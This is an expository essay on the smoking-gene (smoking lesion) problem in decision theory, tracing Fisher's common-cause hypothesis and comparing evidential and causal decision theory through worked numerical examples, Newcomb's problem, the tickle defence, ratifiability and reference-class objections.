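# The smoking-gene problem and the difficulty of formalising it with a predictor

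## What is the smoking-gene problem?

The smoking-gene problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. In the imagined world, smoking is harmless, but smokers still get lung cancer far more often than non-smokers because a certain gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and a high risk of the disease. An agent enjoys smoking but dreads cancer much more, and must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether it carries the gene. Much of the literature calls the problem the smoking lesion, because in many versions the hidden cause is a lesion rather than a gene.

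Most people say that the agent should smoke, because giving up cigarettes will not change whether it has the gene. The case became famous because a major theory of rational choice, evidential decision theory (EDT), seems to imply the opposite. EDT says to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, and smoking is evidence that the agent has the harmful gene. The rival theory, causal decision theory (CDT), says to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, and smoking has no bad effects here. Philosophers have used the case as a counterexample to EDT for decades.

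### Fisher's hypothesis

The smoking gene began as a serious scientific proposal. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients with people in hospital for other reasons and found that the cancer patients were much more likely to be heavy smokers. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, a heavy smoker, was never convinced that this showed causation, as the statistics blog StatsChat (2013) recounts. Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, pointed to two other ways the association could arise. Incipient cancer, with its chronic inflammation, might lead people to smoke, or smoking and cancer might both depend on genotype, with neither affecting the other.

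He then looked for evidence of this genetic influence in twins. Identical twins have the same genotype and fraternal twins do not, so if genes affect smoking, identical twins should have more similar smoking habits. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported German data in which 12 of 51 identical male pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. A critic objected that identical twins might copy each other more. In *Cancer and Smoking*, Fisher (1958) replied with figures on female twins. Among the identical pairs, 4 of the 27 separated at or soon after birth differed in their smoking, as did 5 of the 26 raised together.

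The twin figures suggest that genes influence smoking, but they provide no evidence on whether the same genes cause lung cancer. Fisher thought this likely because he expected groups with different genotypes to have different rates of disease in general. He did not claim to have proved the common-cause explanation, only that nobody had ruled it out. Later research ruled it out. StatsChat mentions experiments showing that smoking could cause cancer in animals, and studies of twins and measured genotypes that found the genetic contribution too small to explain the correlation.

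According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies promoted the genetic story in the 1950s because they believed that people who accepted it would keep smoking. The textbook adds that the companies may have misjudged. A customer who believed the story and followed EDT would apparently still have a reason to quit. Reuben Stern calls the philosophers' version of the case "Big Tobacco's Dream".

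### How the case reached philosophy

Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle described below, contains an early example of the smoking-gene problem that doesn't involve smoking. In Schmidtz and Wright's retelling (*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008), Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to a taste for academic life, or Tom, who did not have the disease. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but people who choose athletics are less likely to be Stu's children, so he wonders whether to become an athlete for the sake of his health. Nozick thought it would be wild to decide on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can affect who his father was.

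Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a general argument on cases with this structure. In one of them, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Uncharismatic kings tend to do such things, and their subjects tend to overthrow them, but lack of charisma causes both the adultery and the revolt. The adultery does not cause the revolt, and Solomon cannot change how charismatic he is. Gibbard and Harper distinguished the value of an act as news from its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants. An agent might try to maximise either. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, restraint would be auspicious for Solomon but not efficacious.

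Other thought experiments have the same structure. In a chewing-gum version, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, but the gum itself doesn't harm the throat. In a toxoplasmosis version, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to stroke a cat it knows is uninfected. Some writers prefer these versions because readers of the smoking case have to keep ignoring what they know about real cigarettes.

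### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. The graph of the smoking-gene problem has points for Gene, Smoke and Cancer, and its only arrows run from Gene to Smoke and from Gene to Cancer. Gene is therefore a common cause, an earlier event that produces two later ones and so correlates them, although neither affects the other. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a more general diagram that also allows an arrow from smoking to cancer. The smoking-gene problem omits that arrow, which makes the cigarettes in the thought experiment harmless.

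If the graph has this shape, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often among people who carry the gene, and also among people who lack it. The gene is said to screen off smoking from cancer, which means that once we know whether someone has the gene, knowing whether they smoke doesn't help us predict whether they get cancer, and vice versa. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach's 1956 principle of the common cause. As *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* reports it, the principle is that if two things are correlated, then one causes the other or they have a common cause that screens them off. The philosopher Arif Ahmed includes this condition in his 2014 statement of the problem, which *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes. In his version, smoking and cancer are uncorrelated both among people who have the lesion and among people who do not.

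But the agent does not know whether it has the gene. Without that knowledge the correlation remains, and the two theories treat it differently.

### A worked example

Suppose that 20 per cent of people carry the gene, and that 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers smoke. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.9 and non-carriers with probability 0.1. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Smoking adds 10 and cancer subtracts 100, so smoking and getting cancer has a utility of −90. In a population of 1,000, the figures are as follows.

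| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene (200 people) | 160 | 144 | 40 | 36 |
| No gene (800 people) | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |
| Everyone (1,000 people) | 320 | 160 | 680 | 100 |

The first two rows show that the gene screens off smoking from cancer. Among carriers, 144 of 160 smokers and 36 of 40 non-smokers get cancer, which is 90 per cent in both groups. Among non-carriers, it is 10 per cent in both. The association appears only in the bottom row, where half of the smokers and about 15 per cent of the non-smokers get cancer. Smokers get cancer more often because half of them carry the gene, compared with 40 of the 680 non-smokers.

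An expected utility is an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For EDT the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities:

EU_e(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(A and O)

Here A is the act, O runs over the possible outcomes (cancer and no cancer), and P(O | A) is the probability of O given A, which equals P(O and A) divided by P(A). The calculation for smoking runs:

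P(smoke) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

P(gene | smoke) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

EU_e(smoke) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

And for abstaining:

P(gene | abstain) = 0.04 / 0.68 ≈ 0.059

P(cancer | abstain) ≈ 0.059 × 0.9 + 0.941 × 0.1 ≈ 0.147

EU_e(abstain) ≈ 0.147 × (−100) ≈ −14.7

If the agent applies the population's figures to itself, then under evidential decision theory (EDT) it should give up a harmless pleasure, because abstaining has a much higher expected utility.

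CDT uses the same utilities with different weights:

EU_c(A) = Σ P(O | do(A)) × U(A and O)

The expression do(A) stands for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Conditioning on smoking, by contrast, means looking at the people who in fact smoke, who are disproportionately carriers of the gene. Intervening on smoking means deleting the arrow from Gene to Smoke on the graph and leaving the rest unchanged. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the operation, with a smoking gene as its example, as disconnecting the agent's action "from all its prior causes."

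The table makes the difference concrete. Imagine that someone compels all 1,000 people to smoke. There are still 200 carriers, of whom 180 get cancer, and 800 non-carriers, of whom 80 do, which makes 260 cases. Now imagine that someone compels all 1,000 to abstain. The number of cases is again 260. Hence:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | do(abstain)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

EU_c(smoke) = 10 − 0.26 × 100 = −16

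EU_c(abstain) = −0.26 × 100 = −26

Smoking wins by exactly the 10 units that it is worth.

Brian Skyrms's version of CDT, which the Stanford Encyclopedia presents alongside those of Gibbard and Harper and of David Lewis, does not use interventions. The agent lists the factors it cannot influence, works out how each act would do under each of them, and averages the results using the factors' unconditional probabilities. Here the only such factor is the gene. Smoking scores −80 with the gene and 0 without it, so its average is 0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × 0 = −16. Abstaining scores −90 and −10, so its average is −26. These answers match those obtained with interventions. Smoking is also better by 10 whether or not the agent has the gene, which decision theorists call dominance. Learning whether it has the gene would therefore not change what the agent should do.

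These numbers can vary within limits without changing the problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a toy model in which EDT's formula gives smoking −7 and abstaining −2; in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) the figures are −19 and −2. The second work also argues that wherever causal probabilities differ from conditional ones, some choice of utilities will make the two theories disagree. In the running example, smoking raises the conditional probability of cancer by about 0.353, which lowers its expected utility by about 35.3 units, so EDT forbids smoking only if the pleasure is worth less than that. An agent who valued the pleasure at 40 would smoke under either theory.

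The problem also depends heavily on the stipulation that smoking is harmless, and Schmidtz and Wright stress that real people are never in a position to be certain of this. On their view, someone who does not know whether Fisher was right should treat the causal structure itself as uncertain, and smoking then no longer appears to dominate. In the running example, suppose the agent gives some probability to the hypothesis that the whole correlation is due to smoking causing cancer, and the rest to the gene story. Smoking then causes an expected loss of 35.3 units times that probability, against a gain of 10, so CDT recommends abstaining once the probability exceeds roughly 28 per cent. A follower of CDT in Fisher's time could therefore sensibly have chosen not to smoke, but the agent in the thought experiment is stipulated to have no such doubts.

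### Newcomb's problem

The smoking-gene problem is usually discussed together with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1 million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone.

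Schmidtz and Wright suppose that the predictor is right nine times in ten. Given that you take one box, your expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Given that you take both, it is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box. CDT favours taking both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they are.

Newcomb's problem closely resembles the smoking case. Two-boxing corresponds to smoking, and the empty box to cancer. In the online essay *Counterfactuals*, anyone who smokes or takes both boxes gets a small gain and, in all likelihood, a big loss. One version of the smoking case in that essay uses the same sums of money as Newcomb's problem, with smoking worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping death from cancer worth $1 million. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) notes that a CDT agent's model of one problem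 also works for the other "with mere renaming". Under CDT, an agent should take both boxes and smoke, whereas under EDT, applied without refinements, the agent should take one box and abstain.

Human opinion does not match either pair. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reports that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice in the smoking case. People disagree far more about Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent chose two boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one. So many people must favour both taking one box and smoking, and they need to explain why the cases differ.

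The wealth of one-boxers is not a reason to treat Newcomb's problem differently from the smoking-gene problem. People who take one box nearly always leave rich, but people who abstain from smoking nearly always stay healthy, and hardly anyone thinks that this settles the smoking case. Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) object that in both cases the choice does not cause the good outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but did not become rich by flying business class.

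A better account separates the two cases by whether the bad outcome depends on the agent's reasoning. A good predictor forecasts the choice that the agent will actually reach, so if the agent reasons its way to taking one box, the predictor has probably foreseen this and filled the box. The gene is not a forecast. It was in place before the agent had any thoughts about smoking, and a sound argument for smoking does not make an agent more likely to have been born with it. *Functional Decision Theory* formalises this difference. Under its theory, FDT, an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. The predictor's forecast depends on that output but cancer does not, so FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the gene case, the combination many people find natural.

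Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who already feels the craving that the gene produces learns nothing more about its genes by smoking, so EDT lets it smoke. But *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) notes that Ellery Eells's version of the defence also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and so to missing out on the million.

The two cases also may not differ in causal structure, though they appear to. The predictor cannot see the future, so it must base its forecast on an earlier state of the agent, such as the state of the agent's brain the night before, and that state also leads to the choice. Newcomb's problem then has a common cause, as the smoking case does, because the earlier state causes both the act and, through the forecast, the contents of the box. Any difference between the two cases must lie in what the common cause is and how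 it produces the act. The genetic Newcomb problem makes such a difference harder to draw, because its predictor fills the box after looking only at a gene correlated with the choice.

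## Does evidential decision theory forbid smoking to an agent who knows its own desires?

EDT forbids smoking in the worked example, but the figures there don't reflect the agent's knowledge that it enjoys smoking. According to the tickle defence, EDT permits smoking once the agent takes that knowledge into account.

The name comes from an imaginary signal. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a player of Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in the little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once the player knows whether the tickle is present, the choice provides no further evidence about the box. Real agents have no such tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that rational agents always have a substitute, the metatickle, which is a proposition describing their own beliefs and desires.

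### The argument

The defence adds two premises to the original story. One is that the gene leads a rational person to smoke only by giving them beliefs and desires that make smoking the best act. The other is that the agent knows what its beliefs and desires are. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Saira Khan sets out the steps formally. Let T be the full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the gene works only through T, then among people who share the same T, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to smoke:

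P(smoke | T and gene) = P(smoke | T and no gene)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so smoking carries no information about the gene either:

P(gene | T and smoke) = P(gene | T and abstain)

Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the gene, so it is no longer evidence of cancer given T. An agent that knows T should use the probabilities given T.

In the running example, suppose that 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers feel a desire to smoke. If everyone with the desire smoked and nobody else did, the smoking rates would be exactly those in the first table. But then nobody with the desire would abstain, and probabilities conditional on doing so would be undefined. So suppose that one person in twenty, whether or not they carry the gene, slips and does the opposite of what they want. (Decision theorists call such a slip a tremble.)

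| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Desire and gene (160 people) | 152 | 8 |
| Desire, no gene (160 people) | 152 | 8 |
| Gene, no desire (40 people) | 2 | 38 |
| Neither (640 people) | 32 | 608 |

Across the whole population smoking is still evidence of the gene, since 46 per cent of smokers carry it and only 7 per cent of non-smokers do. Among the 320 people with the desire, however, exactly half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers are carriers. For an agent that has noticed its desire, the calculation is:

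P(gene | desire and smoke) = 152 / 304 = 0.5

P(gene | desire and abstain) = 8 / 16 = 0.5

P(cancer | desire) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whatever the agent does

EU_e(smoke) = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

EU_e(abstain) = −0.5 × 100 = −50

Smoking scores 10 units higher than abstaining, as it does under CDT. Its score is still −40, but the score for abstaining has dropped from −14.7 to −50. The old figure was for non-smokers in general, most of whom never wanted a cigarette. An agent that wants to smoke can't get their low risk by abstaining, because the desire is evidence of high risk and the agent already knows it has that desire.

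### If the gene does not work only through desire

One way to attack the defence is to change what the gene does. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reports a variant from Bas van Fraassen in which the gene also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Suppose 90 per cent of carriers who try to smoke succeed, but only 50 per cent of non-carriers who try do. If the agent has the desire, its probability of carrying the gene is 0.5 before it acts and about 0.64 once it is smoking. So smoking is bad news again, even for an agent that knows its desires perfectly.

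Ahmed answers that this agent chooses whether to try to smoke, not whether to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. With these numbers, trying brings the pleasure 70 per cent of the time, so it scores 7 − 50 = −43, against −50 for not trying. EDT therefore recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this reply, and it seems right, because an agent should evaluate the acts it can decide on.

The reply does not work if the gene affects the decision itself. Suppose that 90 per cent of carriers who feel the desire decide to smoke after thinking it over, but only 60 per cent of non-carriers who feel it do, perhaps because the gene makes arguments for restraint less persuasive. Of the 320 people with the desire, 144 carriers and 96 non-carriers smoke, while 16 carriers and 64 non-carriers abstain. The probability of the gene is 0.6 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. Under EDT, smoking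 scores −48 and abstaining −26, so the agent should abstain even though it knows its own desires.

Eells ruled this out by assuming that the agent believes the gene has a negligible influence on its judgment of which act is correct, because the influence of whatever made the agent rational "will be overwhelming", as Khan quotes him. This may be true of some agents, but nothing in the original problem excludes a gene that weakens people's resistance to a craving, and such a gene is no stranger than one that produces the craving.

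Huttegger offers a better reply. He says an agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule that it accepts. Someone who thinks a gene is influencing their deliberation does not meet this condition, and partly observes their own actions as an outsider would. Huttegger argues that EDT and CDT recommend different acts only for such agents. He does not claim that these agents are irrational or impossible, so the objection still applies to them.

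Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, took a stronger position in a later chapter, *Decision*. In his version of Fisher's hypothesis, people with the bad form of the gene smoke with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.5. Smokers who believe this think their genes have already committed them to one of two gambles, but they don't know which. Jeffrey concluded that continuing and quitting are not options for these smokers. In his view, they are trying to discover how their minds are already made up, and they can reasonably regard quitting as the better news.

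Jeffrey also had a more general complaint, that such problems specify too much. One can calculate the probability of smoking from the probability of cancer for smokers and for non-smokers, together with the probability of smoking for people with and without cancer. In the first table of the running example, the odds of smoking are (160/100) × (0.147/0.5), or about 0.47 to 1, which is a probability of 0.32. An agent that applies all these figures to itself has therefore assigned that probability to its own smoking before it begins to deliberate. Jeffrey thought that in a genuine decision this probability must be free to change as the agent deliberates.

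### If the agent does not know its desires

David Lewis granted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis describes an agent who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires before he acts", and who may therefore still learn something about them from his act.

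Suppose the agent in the running example is 90 per cent sure that it has the desire, and is as likely as anyone else to act on whatever desire it really has. If it smokes, it becomes nearly certain that it has the desire, and its probability of cancer is about 0.50. If it abstains, it comes to think that it probably never had the desire, and its probability of cancer is about 0.26. The added risk lowers the expected utility of smoking by 24 units and the pleasure adds only 10, so EDT forbids smoking. The defence works in this example only if the agent is at least about 98 per cent sure that it has the desire.

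Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since it requires the agent to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. He argues that if the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, it is fair to assume an agent able to carry out each one. Following Robert Stalnaker, he adds that introspective access need not be conscious, because if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs.

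A stronger reply, which Ahmed borrows from Paul Horwich, is that an agent must know its own beliefs and utilities to apply decision theory. Schwarz rejects this, and I think he is right as far as the mathematics goes.

Evidential decision theory requires only that an agent choose the act that is best by its own beliefs and desires, and an agent could do this reliably without knowing anything about them.

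Ahmed also suggests that deliberation supplies the missing knowledge. An agent that decides to smoke becomes confident that it will smoke, and so learns of its desire. Schwarz objects that this knowledge comes too late. If the agent is already certain that it will smoke, the expected utility of abstaining is undefined, and if it is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news.

Another of Ahmed's arguments does not require full self-knowledge. Suppose that EDT forbids smoking, and that the agent knows both that smoking is the worse news and that it would refrain only for this reason. If the agent refrains, it learns that it tends to follow EDT but learns nothing about its genes. Smoking was therefore not the worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

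Schwarz answers with a case he calls Smoking Lesion 2. Here the gene produces a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, and all of them smoke. The agent lacks the gene and dreads cancer, but doesn't know whether it has the gene or how strong its desires are. Suppose that all 200 carriers in the running example smoke, along with 160 of the 800 non-carriers. Abstaining then proves that the agent lacks the gene, and scores −10. Smoking raises the probability of the gene to 0.56 and scores about −44. EDT therefore forbids smoking. Ahmed's argument does not apply, because the agent doesn't know how much it dreads cancer and so doesn't know which act is worse news for it.

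Overlooking a desire that strong would be odd, though less so for an agent built without introspection, and Schwarz himself is not fully convinced that the case is coherent. He and Ahmed disagree about how much realism matters. Ahmed discusses the medical cases in a chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* on realistic problems. The only realistic Newcomb problems he accepts there are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He thinks neither theory's advice is obviously wrong in those cases. Schwarz replies that many psychologists think people often act on desires they are unaware of. He adds that a case need only be coherent to count against EDT, which is hard to deny if EDT is meant as an account of what rational choice is.

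### Ratifiability

In 1981 Jeffrey proposed his own form of the defence, which does not depend on how the gene works. He argued that agents should judge their options by the beliefs and desires they will have at the end of deliberation. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes it has decided on that act. The test requires a gap between deciding and acting, so that the agent can ask how it would fare if it decided on one act but performed the other.

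Assume that an agent in the running example has not examined its desires, and that its decision is as informative about the gene as smoking itself was in the first table. If it supposes it has decided to smoke, its probability of cancer is 0.5. Smoking then scores −40 and abstaining after all scores −50, so smoking is ratifiable. If it supposes it has decided to abstain, its probability of cancer is about 0.147. Abstaining then scores −14.7 and smoking after all scores −4.7, so abstaining is not ratifiable. Smoking is the only ratifiable act, even though deciding to smoke is much worse news than deciding to abstain.

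Some problems have no ratifiable act. In Death in Damascus, Death has an appointment with a traveller in Damascus or Aleppo, and is very good at predicting where she will be. If she decides to stay in Damascus, she has reason to flee to Aleppo, and vice versa. Some causal decision theorists recommend a mixed strategy, in which she leaves the choice to a chance device with suitable odds. When fleeing is slightly worse in itself than staying, the right probability of fleeing is slightly under one half. Khan shows that Huttegger's model of evidential deliberation reaches this answer only under special assumptions about how fast the agent's beliefs change.

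*Metatickles and Ratificationism* makes a related criticism of Eells. Even if deliberation removes every misleading correlation, his argument that EDT will then choose correctly works only where the right act is dominant. Smoking is dominant in the smoking-gene problem, so this criticism does not affect the case for smoking.

### Demski's argument that the two theories agree

Demski (2017), in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, combined ratifiability with mixed strategies to argue that CDT and EDT permit exactly the same choices. He gives both theories the same causal graph. The graph includes a point D for the agent's decision, which is a choice of probabilities for its acts, and an arrow from D to the act A. He then makes these assumptions:

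- The agent puts more than a minimal probability on an act only if that act has the highest expected utility, by the standard of whichever theory it follows.
- Every act keeps at least that minimal probability, so all the conditional probabilities are defined.
- The agent knows which mixed strategy it has chosen, and the strategy still looks right given that knowledge.
- Nothing except D directly influences A.

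EDT can differ from CDT only if the act is evidence about something earlier that the agent has not observed. Any such evidence would have to pass through D, which the agent already knows, so the two theories agree. Suppose an agent in the running example knows it has chosen to smoke with probability 0.95. Whether it then smokes or abstains depends on chance alone, so neither act is evidence about the gene. Smoking is better by 10 units under both theories, whatever the probability of the gene.

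This agent needs to know its decision but not its desires, so the argument is less vulnerable to Lewis's objection. The argument also works if the gene biases deliberation, since the gene's influence then passes through the decision D. But it fails if the gene affects the act A directly, as in van Fraassen's variant, unless one follows Ahmed and treats trying to smoke as the act.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the agent already knows its decision. If the agent compared possible decisions, deciding to smoke would be evidence of the gene, and EDT would again favour abstaining. Demski acknowledges that the two theories can disagree in that comparison, but answers that an agent that knows its decision cannot make the comparison, because the alternative decisions have probability zero. A defender of the original objection can reply that an agent still making up its mind does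 not yet know its decision. Demski also gives an approximate version of the argument, in which the agent knows its strategy to within a small margin. Its act can then provide only a little evidence about the gene, and less as the margin shrinks.

He later became much less optimistic about the general lesson. His framework cannot represent XOR Blackmail, in which a blackmailer who can predict the agent sends a demand only if either a hidden disaster has struck or the agent will pay, but not both. Paying cannot prevent the disaster, but once the agent has received the demand, paying is evidence that no disaster has struck.

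### Does the defence also lead to taking both boxes?

Eells's version of the defence also leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the theory loses its best-known advantage. The predictor forecasts the choice from some feature of the agent. If that feature influences the choice only through beliefs and desires that the agent knows, the choice gives the agent no further evidence about the box's contents.

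Brian Skyrms questioned whether deliberation would get that far. In his model, the agent gradually becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently looks better, and the correlation between its act and the box's contents fades as it approaches certainty about its choice. An undecided agent at first leans towards taking one box, but stops just short of settling on it, when the correlation has weakened so much that taking both boxes looks just as good. An agent that starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up doing so.

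Huttegger objects that the undecided agent stops too soon. When the two acts look equally good, the choice is still correlated with the contents of the box, so the agent has more to learn about itself. In his model it keeps reflecting until the correlation disappears, and it always ends up taking both boxes. But he accepts that this result fails if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how it decides than it can learn by reflection. The choice then remains evidence about the contents of the box, and EDT may still recommend taking only one box. The corresponding condition in Demski's setting is that the predictor cannot foresee the outcome of the agent's randomising.

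In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) proposes a similar division on different grounds. He argues that followers of EDT should agree with CDT in realistic cases and take one box in the most "supernatural" ones. He reasons that an agent's beliefs about causes should constrain its conditional probabilities, and that causation itself is strange in the supernatural cases.

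EDT's recommendation also depends on the stakes. Khan shows that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is better if it raises the probability of the million by more than the small sum divided by the large one, which is $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001. The same formula gives a threshold of 10/100 = 0.1 for smoking. Self-knowledge therefore has to remove far more of the correlation to make EDT recommend taking both boxes than to make it recommend smoking. If reflection leaves a difference in probability of 0.05 in each problem, EDT recommends smoking and taking one box, the combination many people find natural.

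However, that agreement with intuition depends on the numbers. If cancer were a hundred times worse, the smoking threshold would also be 0.001, and the same agent would have to abstain. Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's problem that someone could almost stage today, with sums of $10 and $1,000. The player has taken a pill that blocks memory, and the experimenter fills the opaque box according to what the player chose in the same situation the day before. The threshold there is 0.01, so EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the player's self-knowledge removes nearly all the evidence that yesterday's choice provides.

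## Do the population's statistics apply to the agent who is deciding?

The tickle defence starts from the population's figures and concerns what an agent that knows its own desires should conclude from them. A more basic objection is that the figures may not describe the agent. A correlation holds within some group of people, and the agent may not be a typical member of that group.

### The charge of inconsistency

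Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) calls the problem ill-posed. The story assumes that people with the gene smoke more than people without it. But if everyone follows EDT and EDT forbids smoking, nobody smokes, with or without the gene. Demski adds that Soares and Levinstein found a similar fault in the related Murder Lesion case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017).

Suppose that the 1,000 people in the first table all enjoy smoking, all follow EDT and all apply the table to themselves. Each calculates −40 for smoking and −14.7 for abstaining, so nobody smokes, although the table has 320 smokers. Each person then expects a cancer risk of 14.7 per cent, which would mean 147 cases. But the abstainers now include all 200 carriers, so 260 people get cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* objects that in such a population the EDT agent's probability distribution "lies to her", and recommends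 that philosophers abandon the problem.

The inconsistency would remain even if EDT permitted smoking. Agents with the same beliefs and desires who follow the same rule without error all do the same thing. If they all smoke, the gene again makes no difference to who smokes. A population of CDT agents would be just as uniform, but this creates no inconsistency for CDT, because CDT doesn't use the proportion of carriers among smokers.

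A consistent account of the problem has to drop at least one of three assumptions: that carriers in the agent's group smoke more often than non-carriers, that everyone in the group has the same beliefs and desires and follows the same rule without error, and that the agent's probabilities match the frequencies in the group.

The reference-class problem is the question of which group's statistics the agent should apply to itself. The agent belongs to the general population, the people who enjoy smoking, the followers of EDT and the people who have heard of the smoking gene, and the figures may differ in each group. A narrower reference class resembles the agent more closely but provides less data. If the class contains only flawless EDT agents facing this same problem, either all of them smoke or none do.

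In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Radford Neal shows how much the choice of class can matter. He considers a predictor in Newcomb's problem that sorts people into broad categories and is right 70 per cent of the time overall. A participant knows he also belongs to a minority, a fifth of the population, that the predictor doesn't take into account. If he has no idea how this minority tends to choose, he should put the chance that the predictor is right about him at only about 56 per cent. Someone in the majority should put it at about 73 per cent. The overall figure mostly reflects the majority, so it is a poor guide for someone who knows he is in the minority.

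### Where the gene acts

Whether the story is consistent depends on how the gene makes people smoke. If it acts on their desires, even a population of flawless EDT agents can show a correlation between the gene and smoking, because carriers are more likely to want to smoke and those who want to smoke do. But the tickle defence then applies to any agent that knows its own desires, so Demski's repaired version uses agents that do not know theirs.

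The gene could instead influence which decision rule people follow, a possibility that Nozick discussed in 1969. Ahmed calls this absurd. A realistic gene would make carriers smoke more even if they had never heard of it. But CDT and EDT agree about smoking for people who know nothing of the gene, so a gene that only affected which rule they followed could not make them smoke more.

Neal accepts this argument for the world Ahmed has in mind, but describes another world in which it fails. Everyone there wants to smoke. At one time everyone also believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it, and some people smoked while others abstained. Later research confirmed the correlation. A trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found no difference in cancer rates, so smoking was not the cause. Interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers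 and non-smokers. The only explanation left is a common cause that affects both people's decision rules and their health. Neal admits that this is implausible, though not much more so than the usual story. He also points out that Ahmed, when writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, allows that a common cause could affect how people deliberate.

Neal's world would match the first table if the 320 smokers followed CDT and the 680 non-smokers followed EDT, but this arrangement is unstable if people know which rule they follow. Only 40 of the 680 EDT followers carry the gene, so an agent that knows it is one of them has a cancer risk of about 0.147 before it acts. If accidental smoking is unrelated to the gene, smoking doesn't change that risk and scores −4.7, against −14.7 for abstaining. EDT therefore recommends smoking to all 680, and the correlation disappears. The story is consistent only if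 the EDT followers don't know that they follow EDT. Neal allows that people may use a decision rule unconsciously, but his version then needs agents that lack self-knowledge, just as the version about desires does.

One contributor to the online discussion *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* calls the question ill-defined if the gene affects the ability to reason, because the agent may then be unable to carry out some strategies. This objection is fair if the gene fixes people's conclusions, but it seems too strong if the gene only makes some conclusions more likely, since advice can be correct even for people who will not always follow it.

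Finally, the gene could act on the execution of a choice already made, sometimes making an agent smoke after it has decided to abstain. Agents that share the same desires and the same rule, and know that they do, can then still act differently, and carriers can smoke more often than non-carriers. The strength of this correlation depends on how often agents in each group fail to carry out their choices. Without such failures, some of the probabilities EDT uses are undefined.

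### Acts that nobody performs

EDT needs the probability of the gene given smoking, which is P(gene and smoke) divided by P(smoke). If the agent is certain that it will abstain, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage of EDT that probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence. But the chapter's definition of independence applies only when the event being conditioned on has positive probability, and smoking has probability zero for this agent.

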